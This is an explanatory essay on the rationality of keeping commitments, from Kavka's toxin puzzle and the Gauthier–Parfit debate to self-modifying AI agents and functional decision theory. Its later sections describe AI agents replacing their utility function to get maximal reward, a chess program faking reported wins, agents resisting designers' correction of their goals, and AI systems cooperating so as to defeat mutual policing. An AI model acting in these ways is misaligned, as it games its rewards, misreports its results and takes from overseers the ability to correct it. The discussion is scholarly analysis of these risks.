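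An agent that knows it is irresolute must decide how far to plan around that fact. In *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, Schwenkler and Bierson discuss two cases from the philosopher Stephen White. In one, you want to call your mother on Mother's Day but expect to say something cruel, so you send a card. In the other, Pierre expects to eventually betray a friend's secret, so he betrays it now, while he can gain something by it. The card seems sensible, but the betrayal does not. Schwenkler and Bierson explain the difference by treating hurting your mother as a bad outcome, which you can reasonably take steps to avoid. Pierre's duty to keep the secret, they say, is more like a rule of chess. It limits what he may consider doing, and expecting to break it later doesn't entitle him to set it aside now.

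Ulysses's detour around the bar resembles the card. Sartre's gambler could likewise leave his money at home because he expects to break his resolution. But if Sun is right that a resolution is like a promise, the gambler could not excuse gambling tonight by saying he expects to give in by Friday anyway.

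## Resolve when keeping the commitment brings only a cost

Most defences of resolve against temptation rely on some flaw in the later agent. The stranded traveller has no such flaw once he reaches town. He is right that paying the driver will cost him 10 and gain him nothing, so if he should pay anyway, the reason can't be that he distrusts his own judgement.

Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, calls the benefit in such cases an "autonomous effect", a term from the philosopher Gregory Kavka for an effect that comes from the decision and not from the act decided on. The driver stops because the traveller intends to pay, and the payment comes too late to influence the driver.

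Verbeek thinks judges can be in the same position. An order of nuns wanted to turn two burnt-out buildings in Manhattan into a homeless shelter, and the city offered them the buildings for $1 each. The building code required an elevator, which the nuns' rule forbade them to use, and the city refused a permit. The nuns never appealed, but Verbeek expects a judge committed to the law would have ruled against them, even though an exception would have suited both them and the city. If people can plan their lives around the law because judges are committed to it, and one exception would not change that, then a judge who looks only at the effects of this ruling has no reason to enforce the code.

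### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) reduced the problem to one person and one intention. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, you intend to drink it the following afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you do. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink it.

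The million is harder to win than it looks, because if you plan to form the intention at midnight and change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink the toxin. Kavka says that at most you intend to intend to drink it.

A device would solve the problem by giving you an ordinary reason to drink. You could hire a hitman to kill you if you didn't drink, or sign a contract giving everything you own to the political party you like least. Intending to drink would then be no harder than intending to go to the dentist. Kavka's billionaire therefore forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the terms of the offer, so the puzzle tests whether you can form the intention by decision alone. People may still have ways round the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone might form the intention easily if she gave in to a superstitious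 fear of being jinxed for taking the million and not drinking.

For a rational person who has no such fears and knows that she is rational, the argument that she cannot win runs as follows.

1. She gets the money only if she intends at midnight to drink the toxin the next afternoon.
2. By the afternoon the money will be in her account or it won't, and drinking will not change that.
3. So she will then have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.
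4. Since she is rational and knows it, she is sure at midnight that she will not drink.
5. Nobody can intend to do something they are sure they will not do.
6. So she cannot intend to drink, and she gets nothing.

Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. If an intention were a command to oneself, a person could simply give the command at midnight. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, so people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like.

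Philosophers disagree about what stops her. Some hold that only a reason for doing something can be a reason for intending to do it. But as Rudy-Hiller (2019) points out in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, a person may settle a question now just to get it off her mind and concentrate on her work. Kavka's own explanation is that she expects to have no good reason to drink. Alfred Mele answered this with the case of Ted, who is under a curse that makes him drink any toxin he comes across. Ted can control only whether he drinks it intentionally, and he keeps his intentions until he finds a reason to drop them. He has no good reason to drink, but he can still win the million by forming the intention at midnight, because he will be ill either way and so will have no reason to drop it later.

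Mele infers that people cannot form an intention if they believe they will not even try to act on it. Rudy-Hiller thinks the obstacle is instead the belief that they will have no motive that could explain the act, even one that would not justify it. On either view, whether a person can intend at midnight to drink depends on what she expects to motivate her in the afternoon. If she expected her own decision to motivate her, she could intend to drink. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that a decision would not motivate a rational person once she had received its benefit.

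### Judging ways of deliberating

Edward McClennen rejects that assumption. In Verbeek's summary, McClennen's rational agent can sometimes treat a past decision as a decisive reason to act. McClennen objects that standard theory makes an agent treat its own later choices as "states of nature", facts to predict and work around. In *Connections*, a chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (McClennen 1990), he presents resolute choice as a pragmatic solution to inconsistency over time. Strotz had offered the agent only precommitment or a plan tailored to its own predicted lapses.

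Resolute choice is easier to defend here than in cases of temptation. The agent choosing between 6 now and 10 later prefers the 6 on day 1, so keeping to the plan gives up what the later agent wants for what the earlier agent wanted. With the toxin, the earlier and later agents agree. If the million counts as 1,000 and the day's illness as -10, having both is worth 990, and the person prefers that to having neither, both at midnight and in the afternoon. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she won't drink and gets 0, while a resolute one gets 990. But by the afternoon, 0 is no longer a possible outcome, because she already has the money and is choosing between 990 and 1,000.

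David Gauthier tried to explain why she should still drink. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, he had argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people benefit from being disposed to cooperate with others who are similarly disposed, and that once someone has this disposition it is rational to act on it. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) gives the idea a more general basis. Suppose a person's aim is that her life go as well as possible. Gauthier applies this aim first to ways of deliberating, though it seems natural to apply it directly to each act and ask which one will make the rest of her life go best. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes her life go best, and an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it.

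This changes the result because how a person deliberates affects which opportunities she gets as well as what she does with them. Someone who will consider only future consequences when the afternoon comes can't sincerely intend at midnight to drink, so she avoids a day's illness but misses out on a million dollars.

One objection is that she would do better to form the intention and then not drink. Gauthier replies that she could do each of these but could not choose them together, because a person who plans to back out does not intend to drink. The best course of action she can choose as a whole is to form the intention and then drink. His critics can accept this and point out that in the afternoon she is choosing only whether to drink.

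Gauthier also compares resolve with a device. Suppose the billionaire would accept a night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth as proof of intention. At eight in the morning, a timer releases the toxin into the tube. Most people would accept a wretched night and a day's illness for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to decide to drink, which earns the same money without the wretched night. Resolve would be the better method if it worked. But unlike the straps, it depends on your still seeing a reason to drink in the morning, and his critics deny that you would.

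### Better off than with no commitment

Gauthier does not think people should keep every commitment they make. In his example, a woman promises to meet a friend the next day no matter what, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He thinks she should break the promise if her friend would hardly mind.

Requiring people to keep only the best commitments they could have made would be too lenient, though. Suppose you offer $100 for an object, then discover that its owner would have sold it for $50. If you felt free to withhold payment for that reason, nobody who understood your reasoning would hand anything over on your promise to pay. You would lose an object worth $100 to you because you insisted on the lowest possible price.

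Gauthier's test lies between these rules. When the time comes to act, the agent compares how well its life will go if it keeps the commitment with how well its life would have gone if it had never made it. If keeping the commitment is at least as good, the agent should do so. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish, and the agent should do whatever is now best.

| Commitment | Result of keeping it | Result of never having made it | Result of breaking it | Verdict |
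|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller promised the driver 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 | Pay |
| He promised 20, though the driver would have taken 10 | 80 | 0 | 100 | Pay |
| A person intended to drink the toxin and got the million | 990 | 0 | 1,000 | Drink |
| He promised to pay the driver's costs, which came to 120 | −20 | 0 | 100 | Don't pay |

Whether a commitment still binds does not depend on the result of breaking it. Once in town, the traveller would have 100 if he broke his promise and 90 if he kept it, but he would have died in the desert without the promise, so he should pay. He can reconsider as often and as clearly as he likes and still reach this answer, because he can apply the test without forgetting or ignoring anything.

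### When a threat fails

A threat also brings its benefit before anyone carries it out. Gauthier imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One proposes to stop helping, because he knows the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone if necessary. The second farmer threatens to let the lane go to ruin. He loses nothing if the threat works, but if it fails, carrying it out will leave him worse off than doing all the work himself.

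Suppose an agent will lose 20 unless it deters someone. A threat will succeed nine times in ten, and carrying out a failed threat will cost a further 50. An agent that makes the threat and means it can expect

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−20 − 50) = −7

An agent that makes no threat loses 20, so the threat is worth making. Suppose the threat fails and the agent loses 20 anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave the agent with −70, which is worse than the −20 it would have had if it had never made the commitment, so under Gauthier's test it should not retaliate.

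The result differs from the traveller's because a promise normally has to be kept after it has worked, while a threat has to be carried out only after it has failed. The traveller has already benefited from his promise when he pays, but an agent whose threat has failed has gained nothing from it to offset the loss from carrying it out.

An agent that knows beforehand that it will not retaliate can't sincerely threaten to. If the other side can recognise a bluff, the agent then loses 20 every time instead of 7 on average. Gauthier admitted that this was embarrassing, since he had defended nuclear deterrence in earlier papers. In those papers he held that an agent should carry out a threat if it was worth making given what the agent knew at the time. By 1994 he thought this ignored what the agent had since learned, which was that making the threat had not been its best course of action.

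But the agent always knew that the threat would fail one time in ten. A failure doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, just as the absence of a fire doesn't show that buying home insurance was a mistake. An agent that made updateless choices, doing what it would have committed itself to before it knew how things would turn out, would retaliate and lose less on average. Gauthier answers that it would also knowingly make its life worse for the sake of an expectation it no longer has. He concedes that no account of reasons can make an agent's acts look best from every point in time.

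The same test rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, you want a neighbour's help and would have to return it later. Without his help you get 5. If he helps and you help him back, you get 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which averages 6.4, so the exchange is worth making. But if you are unlucky, keeping your word leaves you with 0 instead of 5, so you should break it. The only promise you can make is therefore to return his help if you are lucky. Your neighbour gets 10 if he helps and you return it, 0 if he helps and you don't, and 9 if he doesn't help. Your conditional promise would give him an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is less than 9, so he declines.

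Gauthier's solution is to commit to a policy instead of a single act. A firm may announce that it will retaliate against every competitor that undercuts its prices. When retaliating in one case would lose money, it asks whether it is still better off than if it had never had the policy. In the numerical example, if the agent's policy has already prevented three losses of 20, carrying out the fourth threat brings its total loss to 70. Without the policy it would have lost 80, so it should retaliate. If the policy had prevented only two earlier losses, the agent would lose 70 with the policy and 60 without it, and it should retaliate only if it expected enough future benefit from the policy.

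However, no policy can justify what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would lose the agent more if carried out than a lifetime of threats could save. Suppose a threat fails only once in a thousand times, but carrying it out means losing 10,000. The expected loss is about 10, which is less than the 20 the agent would lose without threatening. But an agent that faces ten such dangers in its life can save at most 200 by threatening, far less than it would lose if a threat failed. A rational agent therefore can't sincerely make such a threat. Gauthier adds that threats may be useful only against people who are less than fully rational, because a rational person might respond by adopting a policy of resisting them.

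### Parfit's reply

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, agrees with Gauthier that it can be rational to make oneself trustworthy, but denies that this makes it rational to do what a trustworthy person does. In his example, a drug that protects a man from an armed robber is worth taking, but what the man does under its influence is still crazy.

Parfit's main example involves two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. It seems absurd to say that the second man should now ignore the threat and die.

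Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. He later held that a person should act on a disposition only if acquiring it had actually made his life go better, which is close to the comparison in the 1994 test. Parfit therefore adds to the story that the man's disposition to ignore threats saved his life some time ago, so he has gained from it even if he dies today. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, and if he hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. Gauthier's comparison still implies that he should ignore the threat, but almost anyone would hand over the coconut.

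Gauthier could require instead that the disposition still be worth having at the moment of action. This would save the man on the island, but it would also excuse the traveller from paying. Being trustworthy helps the traveller while the driver is deciding whether to stop. Once the traveller is in town, it is only a burden, and he would do better to lose it just long enough to walk away without paying.

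Parfit also questions whether the benefits of holding a belief show that it is true. Gauthier argues that people do better if they believe that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. But a demon might reward people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, and this would not make the belief true. Parfit adds that the traveller is rescued because he intends to pay, and that the payment itself is an unwelcome side effect. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, similarly denies that drinking the toxin is rational because intending to drink it is.

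The best reply on Gauthier's side is that acts may lack the independent standard that beliefs have. The standard for a belief is truth, which doesn't depend on whether holding the belief is useful, so a false belief stays false even if the demon makes it profitable. Parfit assumes that acts also have an independent standard, which is whether the act will make the rest of the agent's life go best. Gauthier sees no reason to accept this. If the point of deliberating is to make one's life go well, then a way of deliberating that reliably loses people a million dollars, or their lives, is unlikely to be the rational one. On Parfit's view, a rational person would have to work around her own rationality to get the money, and Gauthier thinks we should prefer an account on which she doesn't have to.

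Claire Finkelstein, whose view Verbeek summarises, offers a variation that doesn't appeal to dispositions. She objects that if a habit or disposition makes the agent follow through, the theory describes useful irrationality rather than rational action. She thinks that agents deliberate about an intention and its performance as one package, and that the value of the package decides whether each part is rational. On this view, the traveller pays because paying is part of the package that saved him. This better describes what he might think in town, but it doesn't explain why he should still evaluate the whole package after he has received its benefit.

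Gauthier has the stronger case on the promise, and Parfit on the coconut. Their disagreement affects how a commitment has to work. Both would advise the traveller to become trustworthy if he can. If Parfit is right, the traveller who thinks clearly in town will conclude that he should get rid of his trustworthiness, so he will pay only if he can't get rid of it. His resolve would then work much like a device installed in his character. If Gauthier is right, the traveller can keep the option of leaving, think the matter through and pay because he agrees with the plan.

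According to Verbeek, Gauthier later weakened his position and accepted that someone with no place for morality in his life may have no reason to keep such commitments, just as someone with no place for friendship has no reason to act as a friend.

### Bratman refuses the toxin

One can defend resolve against temptation without accepting any of this. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, gives a further reason for planning, since people need to be able to predict their own actions. But he uses regret to distinguish temptation from the toxin case. Ulysses will regret going into the bar, whereas someone who already has a million dollars in the bank will not regret pouring the toxin down the sink. Bratman therefore thinks that Ulysses should keep to his plan and that the person with the money should not drink the toxin.

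Bratman also holds that a person can rationally form an intention for the sake of its autonomous benefits only if she expects that carrying it out will be rational. She can foresee that drinking the toxin won't be rational, so she can't rationally form the intention at midnight and goes without the million. Gauthier regards this loss as evidence against such a theory. Bratman attributes it to the offer, which rewards an intention nobody has reason to carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that almost everyone expects a good theory of rationality to support resisting temptation, but that there is no such agreement about drinking the toxin.

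Bratman's condition doesn't support paying if the traveller is entirely selfish and will never see the driver again, because he won't regret keeping his 10 any more than the millionaire regrets staying well. Regret can support the promise only if he cares about the driver or about keeping his word. In that case paying brings him something besides a cost, and he no longer faces quite the same problem.

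### Being seen to be resolute

Even if it is rational to pay, the traveller's resolve will not save him unless the driver can detect it. If the driver judges by looks, he may leave an honest man who looks shifty to die in the desert and rescue a liar who looks honest and will keep his money. Ulysses's resolve to go home, by contrast, gets him home whether or not anyone knows about it. Leaving a watch with the driver as security also avoids this problem, because the driver can hold it.

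Kavka's billionaire has a perfect scanner. Wapner (2024) considers an imperfect one, and puts the accuracy of present lie detection at roughly 70 to 80 per cent for both true and false statements. Even at 70 per cent, a person offered the toxin does better by really intending to drink it than by pretending. If she really intends to drink, and drinks whether or not she is paid, she can expect 0.7 × 1,000 − 10, or 690, compared with 0.3 × 1,000, or 300, if she only pretends.

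However, honest travellers do better than liars only if the driver believes them noticeably more often. Suppose the driver trusts 90 per cent of honest travellers and 85 per cent of dishonest ones. The honest can expect 0.9 × 90, or 81, and the dishonest 0.85 × 100, or 85. The dishonest do better, even though the driver nearly always recognises honesty.

The driver's judgement also depends on how many travellers are honest. If the detour costs him 4 and the fare is 10, he should stop only when he thinks the chance of payment is above 40 per cent. Suppose he classifies honest and dishonest travellers alike with 70 per cent accuracy. If only 20 per cent of travellers are honest, then out of every 100 travellers, 14 are honest and look honest, while 24 are dishonest but look honest. Only about 37 per cent of those who look honest will pay, so the driver leaves everyone in the desert. The honest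 travellers die, however firm their resolve, because too few travellers are honest.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can see their intentions imperfectly but well enough to make deceit risky. If so, becoming trustworthy is likely to serve them better than pretending to be. In the 1994 paper he restricts his argument to situations in which sincerity serves the agent better than deception, and supposes that these occur often enough to matter. The theory therefore gives an accomplished liar little reason to reform. According to Parfit, Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive one another, and argued that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would still outweigh the costs. Parfit asks what those benefits could be for someone whose insincere promises work just as well, and doubts that peace of mind, though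 one benefit, is enough.

Translucency also reveals only what someone intends at the time. The traveller may be sincere at the roadside, where even an expert reader of faces would find no deceit, and change his mind an hour later in town. The driver needs to know whether the traveller will keep that intention after he arrives, which depends on how he will reason when he no longer needs a ride. A further difficulty arises when two people each resolve to cooperate only if the other has the same resolve. Verbeek cites Holly Smith's argument that such conditional commitments may not commit either person to actually cooperating.

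People usually judge whether someone's resolve will last by what that person has done before. Verbeek says that a judge's earlier rulings matter to the public mainly as signs of her commitment to the law. A ruling against the nuns is unusually good evidence, because a judge who cared only about the result in front of her would have ruled the other way. But a good record also gives her a reputation to protect, which is an ordinary reason to keep her commitments, in addition to her resolve. Gauthier removes that reason from his main example, in which a farmer needs a neighbour's help with the harvest and promises to return it. The farmer has arranged to sell his land and retire to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone who knew him, so he has no reputation to protect. To decide whether to help, the neighbour has to judge what the farmer will do when he has nothing more to gain.

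## Commitments in an agent that can rewrite itself

Self-modification, meaning an agent's change to its own policy, goals or code, can both create a commitment and undo it. The farmer who plans to retire to Florida can tell his neighbour what he intends, but he can't fix how he will reason after the harvest. A computer program with access to its own code might come close to doing that by adding an instruction to return the help. The instruction would still be there when the time came, unless the program used the same access to delete it once it had the help.

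### Choosing the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, built a mathematical model of an agent that can rewrite itself. They start from a standard setup in which the agent acts and then observes something at each time step. Its policy is the rule that chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. Its utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of these scores. Each step of delay multiplies a score by the same factor γ, between 0 and 1, so Strotz's preference reversals do not arise.

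Everitt and colleagues then give each action a second part. The action at step t becomes a pair:

aₜ = (what the agent does in the world, the policy it will follow at step t + 1)

In another version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function instead of its next policy. An agent that wants to stay as it is picks what it already has. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a single policy can take the agent's whole history into account. A chess program may answer the same opening differently after a thousand games while still following the same policy.

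Everitt and colleagues describe a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward that depends on legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the program replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future, and they compare three ways of doing this. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes it will keep following its current policy even if it modifies itself. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts how it will act after the change.

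Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. If γ is 0.9, a score of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. Suppose the unmodified program would average 0.6 per step, but after the change it would play so carelessly that its original utility function would score it at only 0.1 per step.

| Way of valuing the future | Value of leaving the utility function alone | Value of replacing it | Result |
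|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Leaves it alone |

Everitt and colleagues prove that installing a constant utility function is optimal for a hedonistic agent by its own standard. In the worst case, its only goal would then be to survive and keep receiving its scores. An ignorant agent might damage itself by accident because it does not distinguish harmless rewrites from disastrous ones. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies whose actions are equally good by its original utility function. The proof is that a successor that would act worse after some possible observation lowers the value of choosing it, so an agent that chooses optimally rejects it. The successor it does choose also acts optimally, and so rejects bad successors in turn.

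Self-modification is harmless only if the agent foresees its effects and judges them by its current utility function. Stephen Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that intelligent systems would protect their goals because they would judge changes this way. The proof assumes that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, which is more power than a real system would have, and shows that the agent can still have no reason to misuse that power.

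"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by the original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The result also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board software to report wins that never happened.

### When the agent makes small mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent does not always find the best action. They consider an agent whose choices at the outset cost it at most a small amount ε of expected discounted value. If it can rewrite itself, then by step t its expected loss from that point on can be as large as

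ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything there is to lose. The loss can grow exponentially because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so a large loss far enough away fits within a small tolerance now.

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 after 22 steps and 1 after 44, and it reaches the maximum of 10 after 66. The agent has made no error larger than 0.01 by the standard it used at the start.

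Other imperfections do not build up in this way. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent with slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount rate loses no more than it would if it could not rewrite itself. For example, if every score in its utility function is off by at most 0.01 and γ is 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 from any step onwards. The agent is mistaken about what is best, but the mistake does not grow because the agent still picks the successors it judges best.

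These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every imperfect agent will decay so fast. Someone who cared as little about the future as the agent does would not object to the decay. But people usually make commitments because they care about a later date. Suppose a promise falls due in 50 steps, and breaking it would then lower the agent's utility by 1. At γ = 0.9, that loss counts for about 0.005 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 could drop the promise in a careless rewrite.

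### Installing a promise

A realistic agent holds on to its goals but may still break its promises. The stranded traveller had the same goals in town as in the desert, and those goals tempted him not to pay.

Everitt and colleagues do not discuss promises. They also assume that an agent's self-modifications affect what it observes only through its actions. This excludes cases like the traveller's, because the driver in the desert stops or drives on according to what she expects the traveller to do later. The example below therefore extends their model by letting the driver read the traveller's policy.

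Suppose the traveller is a realistic program. As before, a free ride is worth 100 to it, a ride it pays for is worth 90, and being left behind is worth 0. It can rewrite itself at the roadside and again in the car, when the driver is too far along to turn back. Without a rewrite, the program would refuse to pay in town, so a driver who reads its code would leave it behind. It therefore has a good reason to install the rule "pay after rescue".

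The outcome depends on which part of the program controls rewriting. If the new rule covers only the payment, the old general-purpose optimiser still controls the code during the drive. Keeping the rule is worth 90 and deleting it is worth 100, so the optimiser deletes it before the program reaches town. A driver who reads the whole program foresees this and doesn't stop. The program gets a ride only if the driver has read just the payment rule, and then she isn't paid.

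The promise holds if the rule also governs the next rewrite, as in, for example, "pay after rescue, and until then adopt no policy without this rule". In the car, the program can still change itself, but the part that would gain from the change no longer controls whether it happens. In the model, a policy always chooses both halves of the action, so a new policy can take control of rewriting as well as everything else.

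*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes a system's operating rules, the mechanisms that can change those rules, and the criteria by which the system evaluates a change. The rule that failed in the car left the mechanism and the criterion as they were, while the rule that survived also restricted the mechanism.

The restriction needs to last only until the driver has her money, but it must also cover indirect ways to avoid paying her. The program might keep its rule but spend its last 10 during a stop on the way, leaving it unable to pay. It could also hand control to a second program that never had the rule.

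### Policy or utility function

The traveller could also change what it wants by amending its utility function so that reaching town without paying lowers its utility by 20. At the roadside, this is worth doing by the original function because it leads to 90 instead of 0. In the car, the optimiser can be left in charge of rewriting because it now judges the options by the amended function.

| Option in the car | Value by the original utility function | Value by the amended one |
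|---|---|---|
| Keep the commitment and pay | 90 | 90 |
| Remove it and leave without paying | 100 | 80 |

The optimiser removes a promise stored only in the program's policy, because it uses the original values. If the promise is in the utility function, the optimiser uses the amended values and keeps it, as long as the deduction for breaking it is greater than 10. Realistic agents tend to protect their current goals, which now include the promise. A hedonistic program would still escape the promise by installing a utility function that always gives it the highest score, and an ignorant one might lose the amendment by accident.

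The amended utility function works like a fine that the program charges itself, so the program will still break its commitment if it gains enough by doing so. If it urgently needed the money in town, so that keeping it was worth more than 20, it would not pay. A rule in the policy would make it pay regardless, but a rule covers only what its wording covers. A program told to withdraw 10 from the cash machine has nothing more to do if the machine is broken, whereas a program whose utility function values the driver being paid will look for another machine. The second program might also steal the money, if nothing else in its utility function counted against theft.

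A commitment in the utility function is also harder to undo when it should be undone. If the driver waives the fare and the amendment makes no exception for this, the program will still try to pay, and it will resist any attempt to remove the amendment.

The two kinds of storage can produce the same behaviour. Everitt and colleagues point out that, at least without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action follows the policy. But an agent with that function would care only about following the policy, and would have given up its original goals to keep its word.

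### Predictions from the original code

The program at the roadside rewrites itself because doing so causes the driver to stop. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, can reason the same way. Such an agent is bad at keeping promises for their own sake but will readily install a precommitment device. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows that it will install only some of the devices it needs.

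One example is a program that is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, a causal program rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it does not, because changing its own code would no longer change the copy's. Both programs then defect and get 1. Yet they are identical, so if one had decided to rewrite itself, the other would have too.

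A causal agent therefore rewrites itself to do well in situations that begin after the rewrite, but not in those that began earlier. Soares and Fallenstein argue that others can exploit this. In their Retro Blackmail case, a rich program trades on the stock market, and a researcher has obtained its original source code. She can perfectly predict programs from their code. She can also release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays her $100 million, but she will release it only if she is confident of being paid. The program knows all this and has a chance to rewrite itself before she decides.

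The program would do best to install a refusal to pay, because the researcher would deduce from the original code that it would do this, and would leave it alone. But a causal program treats the probability of an attack as a fixed number r, because the researcher's prediction depends on the original code, which nothing the program does now can change. It expects to lose 150r million dollars if it installs the refusal and 100r million if it doesn't, so whatever r is, it prefers to remain able to pay. If it were sure that the attack was coming, it would even spend $49 million to stop someone else from installing the refusal. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

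If a program recognised that the researcher was predicting whether it would install the refusal, it would expect to lose nothing by installing it and $100 million by not doing so.

The same causal program would install a refusal if the researcher were going to read its code after the rewrite. People can therefore trust such an agent's promises if they will inspect its new code, but not if they rely on predictions made from its old code. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't leave an agent to repair its own way of making decisions, because it would use that same flawed method to judge every proposed repair.

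### Keeping promises without a device

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a different method, meant to make such rewriting unnecessary. An agent that follows functional decision theory treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. Other people may have predicted the agent by computing the same function, in which case their prediction matches its decision, just as two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to the same sum. So when the agent imagines deciding differently, it imagines their predictions changing too.

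In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller stands to lose the equivalent of $1,000,000 by dying and $1,000 by paying, and the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. If an honest traveller has a 1 per cent chance of being left behind and a dishonest one a 99 per cent chance, the expected loss is $10,990 for the honest traveller and $990,000 for the dishonest one. In town, the functional agent still treats its decision as the one the driver predicted, so it pays without needing what Yudkowsky and Soares call "binding precommitments".

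Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one had done so. Binding oneself takes foresight and sometimes money, and an agent that has to do it before each new problem has a poor method of deciding. Parfit would reject the first step of this argument, as he did in his reply to Gauthier. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the claim that agents that reason their way get more of what they want. They also find it strange that the correct theory of rationality should be one that people would hope their children never learned.

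In the car, a functional program could keep its utility function unchanged and leave its optimiser in charge of rewriting. It would not compare 90 with 100, because the driver would have seen through a program that concluded "delete the rule". Its commitment lies in how it evaluates its options. The commitment therefore holds only to the extent that other people can predict the program. If the driver had stopped because she liked the traveller's hat, the program's decision in town would have no bearing on her choice, and a selfish functional program would keep the money.

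MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, analyse the theory as causal decision theory with two changes. First, the agent chooses a rule for deciding instead of a single act, and counts the rule's logical consequences as well as its physical ones. Second, it evaluates the rule without taking its observations as given, a property known as updatelessness, which is why the traveller pays even though he can see that he is already in town. They add that such problems are more pressing for AI systems than for people, because others can copy or inspect a system's code. Cooperation of this kind between AI systems may not always be welcome, since some safety proposals depend on systems policing one another.

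Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that functional decision theory had no satisfactory general account of how to reason about logical impossibilities. If a function in fact outputs "pay", it is logically impossible for it to output "don't pay", but the agent still has to work out what would follow if it did. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved statement were false, which suggests that the task is manageable. But without a general account of how to do it, an engineer could not build the theory into a program.

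### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Philosophers had reached similar ideas without thinking about software. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) discusses a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10. No single piece makes the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many, so she accepts each one and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she could take a large finite number of pieces and avoid expulsion.

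Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded that nothing is wrong with Eve's reasoning and that she merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle, which holds that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects the principle and considers a rule under which agents do what they would have bound themselves to do given their initial beliefs, even if they never had the chance. This rule leads to much the same choices as functional decision theory, but it does not depend on treating a decision as the output of a function.

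Meacham also distinguishes two meanings of binding. An agent that can bind itself may have extra acts available, each of which takes it straight to the end of some plan, or it may have extra willpower. He points out that willpower doesn't help an agent that always follows standard decision theory, because carrying out a plan the theory rejects would mean no longer following the theory. Self-modification gives an agent the extra acts, since it can change itself so that it would no longer abandon the plan.

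In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts for the sake of argument that ideal agents could bind themselves. But on his account, an agent that has done so blindly executes a plan when the time comes and no longer decides anything. He also doubts that agents should bind themselves in advance for situations they have no reason to expect.

Schwarz's argument starts from Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to take that box alone. Functional decision theory and Meacham's rule both recommend taking only the opaque box, and people who do so usually get the million. Schwarz then imagines Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would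 take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new problem, which gives $1,000 to those who would take one box in the original and $1,001,000 to those who would take both.

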